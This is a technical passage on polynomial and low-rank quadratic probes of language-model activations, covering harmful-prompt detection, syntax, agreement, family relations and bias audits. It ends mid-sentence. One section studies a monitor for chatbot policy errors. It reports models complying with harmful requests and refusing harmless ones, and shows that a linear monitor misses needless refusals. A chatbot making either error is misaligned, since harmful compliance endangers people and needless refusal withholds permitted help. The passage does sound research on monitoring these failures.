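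The two categories differ in which terms helped. For private information, adding the quadratic term accounted for six of the eight additional prompts. For stereotypes, it accounted for only one of seven, and the cubic and higher terms accounted for the rest. There are too few prompts to establish why, but the difference may come from their content. A request for an address is harmful mainly when the address belongs to a private person, which could correspond to a product of two features, while a stereotype might involve a group, a trait and a tone. Nobody has checked whether Gemma has these features or whether the probe multiplies them.

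### How many directions and what degree

Oldfield and colleagues found little difference between ranks from 32 to 256. At rank one, where each degree has only one direction, the polynomial no longer reliably improved on the linear probe. They recommend a rank of at least about 32.

The failure at rank one rules out the simplest explanation of the gains, that a single squared score is enough, as it was for mentions of a country in BlueDot's network. A single product of two features could still explain them, because under this definition of rank a product needs two directions, with λs of opposite sign. The published comparisons leave out ranks between 1 and 32, which would show whether two or three directions are enough or whether the improvement comes from many small corrections.

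Training further, to degree 10, improved results little on Gemma. Oldfield and colleagues also note that adding terms often doesn't raise the F1 score steadily, for both polynomials and the early-exit MLP. On some models, a version cut off earlier does better than the full one.

High powers are especially risky on unfamiliar prompts. If a prompt lies twice as far along some direction as anything in the training data, a linear term doubles, a quadratic term quadruples, and a degree-five term grows 32-fold. One extreme direction can then outweigh everything else in the score. The score of an MLP probe like those used here grows only in proportion to the distance, because each unit outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero.

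### Transfer to other datasets

That risk makes results on other datasets interesting. Oldfield and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on WildGuardMix at layer 40 of Gemma to three other datasets without retraining. HarmBench, which has 200 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, was too easy to be informative because the linear probe missed only two prompts and the polynomial probe missed none.

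On ToxicChat, which has 5,083 prompts, the F1 score rose from 46.27 with the linear probe to 57.66 with the polynomial. This is by far the largest gain in the paper. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts, which show where it comes from:

| ToxicChat | Linear | Early-exit MLP | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts caught, of 366 | 288 | 303 | 301 |
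| False alarms, of 4,717 | 591 | 475 | 377 |
| F1 | 46.27 | 52.97 | 57.66 |

The polynomial probe caught 13 more toxic prompts than the linear probe and raised 214 fewer false alarms. Nearly all of the difference in F1 comes from the false alarms. False alarms affect F1 this much because only 7 percent of the prompts are toxic, so even a small error rate on the harmless prompts produces more false alarms than there are toxic prompts.

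All the probes flagged a prompt when its probability of harm exceeded 0.5. That threshold suits the WildGuardMix training data but is probably too low for ToxicChat, where toxic prompts are rare. If a developer raised the linear probe's threshold until it produced only 377 false alarms, and it still caught the same 288 toxic prompts, its F1 score would be 55.9. The new threshold alone would then account for 9.6 of the 11.4 points. In practice, the probe would miss some of those 288 prompts, so the threshold would account for less.

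No threshold would let the linear probe match the polynomial on these prompts, though. To catch 301 toxic prompts, as the polynomial did, the linear probe would need a lower threshold, which can't reduce its false alarms. It would therefore raise at least 591, against the polynomial's 377. This argument doesn't apply to the early-exit MLP, which caught two more toxic prompts than the polynomial and raised 98 more false alarms. Those two probes may differ only in where the threshold falls. The AUROC, or F1 scores over a range of thresholds, would show how much of each difference comes from the threshold, but Oldfield and colleagues report only the results at 0.5.

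The gain is smaller on the OpenAI-Moderation dataset. Of 522 harmful texts, the polynomial probe caught 470 and the linear probe caught 446. The polynomial probe also raised fewer false alarms, 370 compared with 378, and its F1 score was 69.02 compared with 66.27. Because the polynomial probe again did better on both measures, a different threshold would not let the linear probe match it.

Some of these false alarms are debatable. Oldfield and colleagues list examples that the datasets label harmless, including requests for other users' prompts and for bikini wallpapers. Both the polynomial and the early-exit MLP flagged all of them, which Oldfield and colleagues consider reasonable given the standard the probes learned from their training labels. If many of the disputed prompts are harmful by that standard, a probe improves its F1 score on ToxicChat partly by departing from it. The increase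 in toxic prompts caught, 13 out of 366, is easier to interpret.

The transfer results still suggest that the polynomial learned more than the quirks of WildGuardMix, since learning only those should have made it worse than the linear probe on other data. But the results cover only one layer of one model. The same experiment might well turn out differently on Qwen, where the gain on the validation set disappeared on the test set.

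### What the neuron pairs explain

Oldfield and colleagues say a second advantage of polynomials over MLP probes is that their scores can be attributed exactly to pairs of neurons. But in their example, the request for nuclear bomb instructions, the two leading pairs added only 0.005 each to a score of 18.11. Without both pairs, the score would be 18.10, and the probability of harm would still exceed 99.99999 percent. Other pairs lowered the score by similar amounts (0.005 for neurons 1821 and 4607). Someone who read only the list of top pairs would learn almost nothing about why the probe flagged the request.

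If no pair adds more than about 0.005, raising the score by one point takes at least 200 pairs, and a score of 18.11 takes more than 3,600. The real number is probably much higher, because the probe spreads its weight over nearly all of the 14,448,000 pairs of different neurons in Gemma's activation vector. Most pairs will contribute far less than 0.005, and many contributions will cancel.

It is also unclear how much the pairs mattered for this prompt. The 18.11 includes the bias and the linear part, which Oldfield and colleagues don't report separately. If those two came to 17, all the squares and products together would have added only about one point. The request is so blatant that a cascade might have stopped before reaching the quadratic term. A harmful prompt that the linear probe missed and the quadratic term caught would better test what the interaction terms contribute.

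Even an exact calculation depends on conventions. A rotation of the activations would produce a different list of pairs for the same score. So would a change in the zero point of each neuron. If m₁ and m₂ are the averages of two neurons over the training data, then

(z₁ − m₁)(z₂ − m₂) = z₁z₂ − m₂z₁ − m₁z₂ + m₁m₂

so a pure interaction between centred neurons is, in terms of the original activations, partly an interaction and partly a linear effect of each neuron. How much of a score belongs to pairs and how much to single neurons therefore depends on the rescaling that comes before training.

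The same probe's quadratic term is also a sum of only 64 numbers, one for each direction. Someone could rank these numbers for a given prompt and then look at which other prompts score highly along the leading directions, which would at least reduce the explanation from millions of items to a few dozen. Different sets of directions can produce the same quadratic term, but rotating to the axes where the products vanish, as BlueDot's contestant did, gives a standard choice.

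Oldfield and colleagues suggest making the attributions easier to read by limiting the interactions to a few important neurons, or by replacing the neurons with the outputs of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents an activation vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. With 50 active features, each prompt would have only 1,225 pairs to inspect. If the features had recognisable meanings, a large contribution from one pair could indicate an interaction between two properties of the text.

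## Agreement between two words, and between a request and its answer

Some labels describe a relation between two activation vectors, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject or whether a chatbot's answer suits the request. A linear probe that reads both vectors, x and y, gives the pair a score f(x) + g(y). If two matched pairs swap partners, their total score stays the same, so a linear probe can't give both matched pairs positive scores and both swapped pairs negative ones. A linear probe can't compute exclusive or for the same reason. The probe needs a term that multiplies the two vectors.

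### Distances in a syntax tree

Researchers have used products of this kind to study grammar since 2019. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning tested whether two language models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, represent whole dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased cats", "the" links to "dog", and "dog" and "cats" both link to "chased", so "the" and "cats" are three steps apart.

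Their structural probe learns a matrix B and predicts the number of steps between two words with activation vectors h and h′ as

‖Bh − Bh′‖² = Σ_r (u_r·h − u_r·h′)²

where the u_r are the rows of B. This is a low-rank quadratic probe on the difference between the vectors, limited to adding squares. Multiplying out each square gives a term −2(u_r·h)(u_r·h′), which combines a score from one word with a score from the other.

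The squared distance between two words can equal the number of steps between them in a tree. Suppose each link in the tree has its own coordinate, with "chased" at (0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "the" at (1, 1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 0, 1). The difference between "the" and "cats" is (1, 1, −1), whose squared length is 3 because each of the three links on the path between them adds 1.

Hewitt and Manning found a matrix that works for ELMo and another that works for BERT, but none for their baseline representations. They could also read a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its vector after a linear transformation.

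White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether a more flexible distance would recover the trees better. They used kernels, which replace the dot product of two transformed vectors with another function and leave the number of parameters unchanged. A polynomial kernel raises the dot product, plus a constant, to a chosen power. A radial-basis function (RBF) kernel turns the squared distance D into 2 − 2exp(−D/2σ²), where σ is a constant. These are the percentages of tree links that each probe recovered from multilingual BERT:

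| Language | Original probe | Polynomial kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 |

The RBF kernel did best in all six languages, and White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and also found the RBF kernel more effective than the original probe on BERT.

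The conclusion doesn't follow from the table, because the RBF distance always rises when D rises. The probe recovers a tree by connecting the words with the shortest available links, and the choice of links depends only on the order of the distances. So if the original probe and the RBF probe use the same matrix B, they recover the same tree. A quadratic distance with the RBF probe's B would have done just as well, so the improvement must come from how training chose B.

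The shape of the RBF curve may explain this. With σ² = ½, squared distances of 1, 3 and 6 become 1.26, 1.90 and 1.995. The curve is almost flat beyond a few steps, so training has little effect on the distances between far-apart words and mostly adjusts those between close ones, which matter most for recovering links. White and colleagues give the same explanation for another result, that the RBF probe ranked the distances between all pairs of words less accurately than the original probe in English, Finnish and Korean.

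The polynomial kernel is a better test of extra interactions because it can change the order of the distances. It recovered more links than the original probe in two languages and fewer in the other four.

### Subjects and verbs from different sentences

Lee and Kondor compared linear and quadratic scores on subject–verb agreement. Let a be +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and let b be the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree when ab = 1, which is the negation of exclusive or.

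They ran three Pythia models on sentences from the Universal Dependencies English Web Treebank, a public collection of annotated English text. The annotations include each word's part of speech, number, tense, punctuation class and grammatical role. For each possible value, such as "plural" or "past", they trained a linear probe on the vectors of single words, making 30 probes. Then they paired subjects with verbs and applied all 30 probes to both words, which gave 60 scores per pair.

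The last step was to train a small classifier, or head, on the 60 scores to predict agreement. The linear head has 61 coefficients. The full quadratic head adds 1,830 squares and products, for a total of 1,891. The rank-one head has the form

s = w₀ + w·x + α(u·x + b₁)(v·x + b₂)

where x is the list of 60 scores. It has 184 coefficients and multiplies just two weighted sums. One sum could measure the subject's number and the other the verb's.

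As a comparison, Lee and Kondor also trained probes on the raw activations of both words, with and without products. These are the AUROCs on test pairs:

| Input and probe | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 scores, linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| 60 scores, full quadratic | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| 60 scores, rank one | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| Raw activations, linear | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
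| Raw activations, with products | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |

The rank-one head beats the linear head by 16.8 to 20.0 points. Over ten resamples of the data, its AUROC had a standard deviation of at most 0.004, so chance can't explain the difference.

The linear head still does much better than 0.5, probably because singular words are more common than plural ones. Suppose a linear score counts the singular words in a pair. Disagreeing pairs score 1, singular pairs 2 and plural pairs 0. Singular pairs then rank above every disagreeing pair and plural pairs rank below, so the AUROC equals the share of agreeing pairs that are singular. If that share were three quarters, a linear head with perfect information about number would have an AUROC of 0.75. Lee and Kondor don't report the share, but their results are close to 0.75.

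The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the heads couldn't use signs that the two words belonged together. But this also means that Pythia never processed them as a subject and its verb, so it can't have computed whether they agreed. It represented the grammatical number of each word separately, in a form that linear probes could read, and the head combined them by multiplication. The 20-point gain clearly shows better detection, but it doesn't reveal a nonlinear representation in the model.

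This kind of result was also predictable, because Lee and Kondor chose a label that is a product by definition. It shows that a quadratic head can learn such a product from 4,000 training pairs, but not how often the labels developers care about are products.

The size of the gain depends on this choice, and it was smaller with their other labels. When the label was whether the words agree and the verb is in the past tense, the gain fell to between 3 and 5 points, because a linear score can often separate cases that meet both conditions from the rest. For labels about a single word, such as whether it is a singular noun acting as a subject, adding all squares and products to the linear head raised the AUROC by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and cubic terms added at most another 0.1.

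Lee and Kondor also tried the exclusive or of agreement and past tense. This label is a product of three features, which a quadratic head can't represent in general, yet the rank-one head reached about 0.80 on all three models. One tense is probably more common in the data, in which case agreement alone (or its opposite) predicts the label most of the time.

### Why the smaller quadratic head won

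Every rank-one head is also a full quadratic head with particular coefficients. The full quadratic head could therefore have matched the 0.955 on Pythia-410m, and its 0.872 is a failure to find the right coefficients. The AUROCs on the training pairs show why:

| Model | Full quadratic, training | Full quadratic, test | Rank one, training | Rank one, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.927 | 0.901 |
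| Pythia-160m | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.959 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.967 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic head ranked almost every training pair correctly, but its AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.18 on new pairs. The drop for the rank-one head was 5 to 11 times smaller. The full head has 1,891 coefficients and 4,000 training pairs, or about two pairs per coefficient, so it overfits. The rank-one head has about 22 pairs per coefficient.

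Part of the difference may come from the training procedure. Lee and Kondor trained rank-one heads from 30 to 50 random starting points and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data. They used a single standard penalty on large weights for their logistic-regression probes. A stronger penalty might have helped the full quadratic head, though the gap was 7 to 8 points.

Someone who knows which properties interact doesn't need the search. In a related test on Pythia-410m, Lee and Kondor gave a head only the three number scores for each word and the three products of matching scores, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.863. A linear head on probe scores reached 0.705, while a fixed rule that applied thresholds to the scores, with no trained head, reached 0.805. The rule beat the linear head because comparing two yes-or-no answers is a nonlinear step.

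### Products of raw activations

The probes on raw activations did worst. Each score is a weighted sum of neurons, so a linear probe on the raw activations could have reproduced the linear head on the scores exactly. But on Pythia-410m, the linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.755 for the linear head on the scores. Much of this gap must come from fitting 2,048 weights to the same limited set of pairs.

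The heads on scores also benefited from more labelled information than the raw probes. Lee and Kondor trained the 30 probes on words labelled for number, tense and the other properties, while the raw probes learned only from whether pairs agreed. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of working with scores, though it is useful to a developer who has labels for the component properties.

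The raw probe with products had a further handicap. It multiplied each neuron in the subject's vector only by the same neuron in the verb's, which on Pythia-410m gives 1,024 products out of more than a million possible ones. Suppose the model writes number along a direction p of length one, spread evenly over all 1,024 neurons, so that the subject's vector is ap plus noise and the verb's is bp plus noise. The useful product is

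(p·h)(p·h′)

where h and h′ are the two vectors. If the noise in each neuron has a standard deviation of 0.5, this product equals ab with an error of about 0.75. Adding up the products of matching neurons also gives ab on average, but with an error of about 8, because it includes the noise from every other direction. A matching-neuron probe mostly measures how similar the two vectors are overall, and number is only a small part of that.

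Lee and Kondor leave out an obvious comparison with a rank-one probe on the raw activations, trained on agreement alone. This probe could represent the useful product, but it would have 4,097 coefficients for its two directions and their weight, not counting any linear part, so it might still overfit 4,000 pairs. Their results don't show whether it would do better or worse than the heads on scores.

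### Refusals that don't match the request

Lee and Kondor's second example concerns chatbot safety. A chatbot makes a policy error if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The label for a policy error is therefore the exclusive or of "the request is harmful" and "the model refuses".

They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The model answered each request twice, once with a system prompt telling it to be strictly safe and once with one telling it only to be helpful. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each of the 2,000 answers was a refusal. A disclaimer followed by the harmful content counted as compliance, and a polite reply with no substance counted as a refusal.

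Lee and Kondor then trained one linear probe to detect risk from activations on the request and another to detect refusal from activations on the answer. On held-out examples, a linear head on the two scores predicted policy errors with an AUROC of 0.906. The rank-one head reached 0.976 and the full quadratic head 0.974.

If all four combinations of request and answer were equally common, the linear head would be close to 0.5. It does much better because, in all likelihood, most errors are of one kind. Let risk be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, let refusal be +1 or −1 in the same way, and subtract refusal from risk:

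| Request | Answer | Policy error | Risk minus refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Complies | Yes | 2 |
| Harmful | Refuses | No | 0 |
| Harmless | Complies | No | 0 |
| Harmless | Refuses | Yes | −2 |

This linear score ranks harmful compliance above all correct behaviour and needless refusal below all of it. As with singular and plural pairs, its AUROC equals the share of one kind of error, here harmful compliance, among all errors. An AUROC of 0.906 would correspond to about nine cases of harmful compliance for every needless refusal.

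Lee and Kondor don't publish the number of errors of each kind, but results from a related experiment support the same conclusion. Qwen-2.5-3B refused 0.5 percent of harmless requests and complied with 39.5 percent of harmful ones. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0 and 73.8 percent. The strict system prompt may have made needless refusals more common in the main experiment.

The linear score above ranks needless refusals lowest, so a monitor that flags high scores would miss all of them, despite the AUROC of 0.906. This doesn't matter to a developer who is worried only about harmful compliance, but catching both kinds of error requires a nonlinear step. That step could be two thresholds, one on risk minus refusal and one on refusal minus risk, instead of a learned product.

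The rank-one head had no advantage over the full quadratic here because the full quadratic was already small. With only two scores, the full quadratic has six coefficients, while the rank-one head, as Lee and Kondor write it, has ten. Low rank helps when there are many possible products and few of them matter.

The component probes were also nearly perfect, with AUROCs of 0.999 for risk and 0.992 for refusal. They would presumably make more mistakes on borderline requests, and a mistake in one component but not the other reverses the answer of an exclusive or. If each component were right 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, their combination would be right only when both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. No choice of head can correct these errors if the scores are wrong.

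### Family relations and the reversal curse

In the agreement experiment, the head alone computed the product. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for models whose own representations have a structure that can be read using products, in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*. They studied the reversal curse, in which language models that have learned "A is the parent of B" tend not to infer "B is the child of A".

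Kim and colleagues invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained small transformers from scratch on sentences about who is whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For half the families, they left out every statement about fathers and mothers. A model could infer these missing facts by reversing or combining others. For instance, if a child is a man's son, the man is the child's father. They trained 27 models with different random seeds and different amounts of weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. Models trained with little weight decay failed on the missing facts, while some trained with more answered almost all of them correctly.

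To compare these models with the ones that failed, Kim and colleagues took the activation vectors s and o for pairs of people and fitted three descriptions of each relation at every layer:

- A linear map predicts the object's final-layer representation as Ws + b.
- A translation predicts the object's vector as s + v, with the same v for everyone.
- A bilinear probe scores each pair as sᵀMo, where M is a table of 896 × 896 weights.

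They fitted the bilinear probe, the linear map and the translation on 125 families and tested them on 125 others. A method that recognised the family and the relation but ignored the subject would be right a third of the time. In the models that had overcome the reversal curse, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95 percent, with its best results in layers 6 to 9 of 12. The linear map and the translation stayed near or below one third on average, although the translation worked for husbands and wives. In the models that had not overcome the curse, all three did poorly.

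The gap between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Kim and colleagues fitted the bilinear probe to labels for every ordered pair of 1,250 people, about 1.56 million pairs. They estimated the linear map from the model's derivatives on ten examples per relation, and the translation by averaging differences. More examples didn't improve the linear map, but it was never trained on labels as the bilinear probe was. Neither the linear map nor the translation is a linear probe on the pair of vectors, which, by the swapping argument, couldn't match husbands to wives in any model.

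Comparing the successful models with the failed ones is more informative. In both groups, the bilinear probe had about 803,000 weights per relation and was trained by the same procedure on the same kind of families. If its size alone explained its success, it should have succeeded on the failed models too. Something about the successful models' activations allowed one table of weights to work for families outside the probe's training data.

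Kim and colleagues also tested whether the tables behave like the relations they describe. Transposing the table for "husband" gave a good probe for "wife". This adds little, because

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

and "o is the husband of s" means the same as "s is the wife of o" in these families. The transposed table gives every couple the same score as before, and the test only checks that the scores also pick out the right partner when one starts from the husband. A stronger test multiplied the tables for "husband" and "mother" and used the result to find fathers. It worked well in the same middle layers, although nobody had fitted the product to data about fathers.

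They then edited single facts by fine-tuning, changing who a person was married to. Both groups of models learned the new fact, but only the successful ones also updated what follows from it, such as who the children's father is. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy predicted how well edits carried over to related facts, with an R² of 0.939. Because the successful models did better on both measures, some other difference between the groups could produce this correlation. Editing worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear probe was most accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that edits work best where the model is still forming the representation.

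Intervening on the structure itself would give better evidence that the models use it. Kim and colleagues propose looking for attention heads that carry out the multiplication, since attention compares two tokens by multiplying together a transformed vector from each. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether large pretrained models store relations in the same way.

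## Bias audits with 300 examples, and how interaction terms overfit

In the experiments on agreement and family relations, researchers chose labels that are products by definition. In audits for social bias, by contrast, a single word usually decides the label. Hai and Li (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on such audits, with 300 sentences each, in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, and the nonlinear probes usually did worse. Their results show that flexibility can make a probe worse when it has little to gain from it.

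### 72 audits on six models

Hai and Li wrote pairs of template sentences about professions, traits and activities. The sentences in each pair differed only in a demographic marker, such as "man" or "woman". A probe had to identify the group from the middle-layer activations, averaged over the tokens. The audits covered gender, race, religion and age in six models: BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2.

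Most real sentences don't mention any group. To imitate this, Hai and Li mixed in neutral sentences about a "person" or "individual" and gave them random labels. The share α of sentences with a marker was 1, 0.3 or 0.1, which makes 72 settings in all.

No probe can predict a random label, so α limits the AUROC. When markers are easy to read, a perfect probe ranks a positive–negative pair correctly if at least one of the two sentences has a marker, and guesses if neither does. Its AUROC is therefore

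1 − (1 − α)²/2

which is 1, 0.755 and 0.595 for the three values of α. In Hai and Li's main experiment, linear probes reached 1.000 for every model and type of bias when all sentences had markers, and between 0.67 and 0.73 when α was 0.3.

They then tried two nonlinear probes on the 72 settings: an MLP with a single hidden layer and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel. The support vector machine scores a sentence by its similarity to the training sentences.

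| Probe | Median AUROC difference from linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Signal detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
| Kernel | −0.068 | 0 | 46 of 72 |
| MLP | −0.015 | 4 | 53 of 72 |

A signal counts as detected if the probe's AUROC is too high to be plausibly due to chance. With 300 sentences, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.033. Hai and Li multiplied this by 1.4 because cross-validation makes chance results more variable, so a probe has to score above about 0.577. When α is 0.1, even a perfect probe only reaches 0.595, so losing 0.068 is enough to put it below that threshold. An auditor using the kernel probe would have missed at least 23 signals that the linear probe found.

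Neither nonlinear probe was explicitly quadratic. An RBF kernel contains products of neurons, but it includes products of every degree and fixes their relative weights in advance. A low-rank quadratic probe might have done better. The study is therefore evidence about how flexibility in general hurts performance, and only indirectly about pairs of neurons.

### When a nonlinear probe could help

Hai and Li explain the result with a simple model of the activations. Sentences about one group form a normally distributed cluster, sentences about the other group form a second cluster with the same covariance, and neutral sentences form a third one halfway between them. Without the neutral sentences, equal covariances already make the best probe linear. The neutral sentences don't change this. Let t be a sentence's position along the best linear direction, measured in standard deviations from the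 midpoint, and let s be the distance between the two groups. With equally common labels, the odds of a positive label are

[α·exp(st/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α] / [α·exp(−st/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α]

As t increases, the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks. Ranking sentences by t therefore ranks them by their odds, and no classifier can rank them better.

The argument assumes that the groups have equal covariances and that the neutral sentences are centred. Squares and products can help if the covariances differ, and small nonlinear gains are possible in principle if the neutral sentences are off-centre. For religion in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, the neutral sentences lay beyond the centre of one group.

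Curvature could also produce gains. If the clusters lie on a curved surface, a linear probe can use only the straight-line distance between them, while a probe that followed the surface could use the longer distance along it. Hai and Li tested this on artificial spheres with noise in every direction. A scoring rule given the exact sphere reached an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe, and the kernel and MLP probes did no better. The noise had destroyed the information a curved probe would need.

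All four of the MLP's gains occurred when α was 0.3, and the largest was 0.035. Three were on BERT-base, where the linear probes had fallen furthest below the theoretical maximum. Hai and Li therefore recommend a nonlinear probe mainly as a diagnostic for cases where the linear probe falls clearly short of that maximum. The gains may also be partly due to chance, since they were small and there were only four in 72 comparisons.

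### How many labellings a probe can fit

A probe can overfit when it has enough freedom to fit its training labels whatever they are. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. It applies to points in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. For N such points in d dimensions, a linear probe with a bias can separate

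2 · Σ_k C(N − 1, k)

of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, where k runs from 0 to d and C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. For three points in a plane, the formula gives 8, which is all of them. For four points, it gives 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the missing two are the exclusive or and its opposite.

The sum includes every labelling as long as N is at most d + 1. A linear probe on Gemma's 5,376 neurons can therefore separate 5,377 points in general position under any labels. Setting each point's score equal to its label, +1 or −1, gives 5,377 linear equations in 5,377 unknown coefficients, and general position guarantees a solution. With twice as many points, 10,754, the probe can separate exactly half of all labellings, and with many more it can separate almost none.

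A quadratic probe is a linear probe with each square and product of the inputs added as a coordinate. The same formula applies if the points are in general position in that larger space. The full quadratic probe on Gemma has 14,458,753 coefficients, so it can separate that many points under any labels. This is about 167 times the number of training prompts in WildGuardMix. If those prompts had random labels, a linear probe would almost certainly fail to fit them all, but a full quadratic probe could fit every one.

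### What the count leaves out

Cover's formula doesn't explain why the kernel probe did worse than the linear one, because even the linear probe could have fitted any labels. Each probe trained on 240 of the 300 sentences at a time, fewer than the 768 to 3,584 neurons per vector in the bias audits' models. In a related experiment with α at 0.3, Hai and Li found that the linear probe's AUROC on its training sentences stayed close to 1, although 70 percent of those sentences had random labels. Similar probes still reached about 0.7 on new sentences, where the maximum possible was 0.755, so a probe can memorise noise and still predict well.

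With so few examples, many sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly, and which set training produces depends on the scale of the inputs and the penalty for large weights. We can see how with a very simple probe whose weights are the sum of its training vectors, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label. The score of a new sentence is then the sum of its similarities to the training sentences, with the same signs, where the similarity of z and z′ is z·z′. The marker contributes consistently to these similarities, and everything else in the sentence contributes noise.

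If 768 neurons vary independently with a variance of 1, the noise in one similarity has a standard deviation of √768, or about 28. If their 295,296 squares and products enter on the same scale, they add noise of about √295,296, or 543, which is almost 20 times as much. In a bias audit, they add hardly any signal.

If the researcher multiplies every square and product by 0.01 before training, each one counts for a ten-thousandth as much in the similarity, and their combined noise falls from 543 to about 0.05. The probe has as many coefficients as before and can still fit any labels, but its predictions are now almost the same as the linear probe's. For a probe with a penalty on squared weights, this rescaling is equivalent to penalising the weights on the squares and products 10,000 times more heavily. That penalty would also suppress any real interaction that wasn't very strong.

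The polynomial kernel (1 + z·z′)² measures the similarity of two activation vectors, z and z′, using all neurons, their squares and their pairwise products without listing them. A probe with this kernel learns only one number per training example. An RBF kernel corresponds to infinitely many products, yet support vector machines that use it still often classify new examples well, because they choose the separating function with the widest margin between the classes.

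The bias audits show that a wide margin does not guarantee a good probe. An RBF kernel gives every neuron the same influence on the similarity of two sentences. Sentences about a male nurse and a female nurse therefore look almost identical, because the word that decides the label changes the similarity only slightly. That may be why the kernel probe did worse than the MLP, which can learn which directions to use. Hai and Li attribute the losses more generally to variance, meaning that the nonlinear probes depended too much on which 300 sentences they were trained on.

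A stronger penalty also makes additional data more helpful. With the standard penalty, doubling the data reduced the linear probe's gap between training and test AUROC by only 4 to 8 percent. With a penalty 100 times as strong, doubling reduced the gap by 18 to 23 percent.

### Grammatical number at larger sizes

Lee and Kondor measured the practical cost of adding every pair. Their test on singular and plural words, in which the full quadratic probe took 44 minutes to train on Pythia-70m without beating the linear probe, also included two cheaper quadratic probes and two larger Pythia models. These are the balanced accuracies:

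| Probe | 512 neurons | 768 neurons | 1,024 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.919 | 0.926 | 0.929 |
| Linear plus squares only | 0.920 | – | – |
| Full quadratic | 0.917 | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| Quadratic on 64 dimensions | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.855 |

The number of coefficients in the full quadratic probe rises from 131,841 at 512 neurons to 296,065 at 768 and 525,825 at 1,024. Lee and Kondor could not train the two larger versions with the computing resources they had. A kernel version would avoid these coefficients, but the computation it needs grows with the number of training examples instead. There was little reason to try one for this label, because grammatical number is represented almost linearly.

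### Five ways to restrict the products

Each common way of restricting interaction terms assumes something about where the useful interactions are.

A low-rank probe assumes that a few directions carry the interactions. In Lee and Kondor's experiment on the area of a rectangle, the target was a single product in 64 dimensions. A rank-one probe with 196 coefficients achieved 98.4 percent of the full quadratic probe's R². But cross-validation selected rank 16, which takes 2,161 coefficients, slightly more than the full probe's 2,145. Low rank saves coefficients only when the rank is small compared with the number of neurons. Low-rank probes are also harder to train, because the loss is no longer convex and training can stop at a poor solution.

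Projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions works only if the projection preserves the interacting features. Principal component analysis, the usual method, keeps the directions along which the activations vary most and ignores the labels. On the largest Pythia model, a quadratic probe on 64 such directions scored 0.074 below the linear probe on all 1,024 neurons. In a synthetic test of moving probes between models, Lee and Kondor kept eight principal components. Accuracy was 0.996 when the activations contained only relevant features, but fell to 0.573 when they added 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation. The contestant who solved BlueDot's puzzle with eight components was lucky that the hidden feature lay along a high-variance direction. If researchers have labels for the component properties, they can instead project onto the scores of trained linear probes, as in the agreement experiment.

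Using a weight penalty means assuming that most interactions are weak on the chosen scale. Since the products and the neurons can have very different scales, a single penalty for both is arbitrary. A developer can instead choose separate penalties using validation data. A strong enough penalty on the products makes the probe linear, so a careful search should rarely do much worse than a linear probe.

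Selecting a few pairs assumes that the interaction involves only those neurons. In the residual stream, whether this holds depends on the basis, and a feature spread over thousands of neurons produces millions of small products. Selection from a small sample is also unreliable. With 300 examples and random labels, one would expect fewer than one of 768 neurons, but about 150 of their 294,528 pairs, to have a correlation with the label beyond 0.2 in either direction. A probe that keeps the 50 pairs most correlated with the label could easily end up with only chance correlations.

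The hierarchical lasso, which Jacob Bien, Jonathan Taylor and Robert Tibshirani proposed in 2013, reduces the number of candidate pairs. A lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The hierarchical version also lets a pair enter the model only if both of its neurons have individual weights. If 20 of the 768 neurons have weights, only 190 pairs remain. A weaker variant requires only one neuron in the pair to have a weight.

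This rule assumes that neurons which matter together also matter separately. For a balanced exclusive or with features coded as +1 and −1, they don't, because only ab matters. The rule therefore works against the very product that the probe needs. If the features are coded as 0 and 1 instead, the exclusive or is

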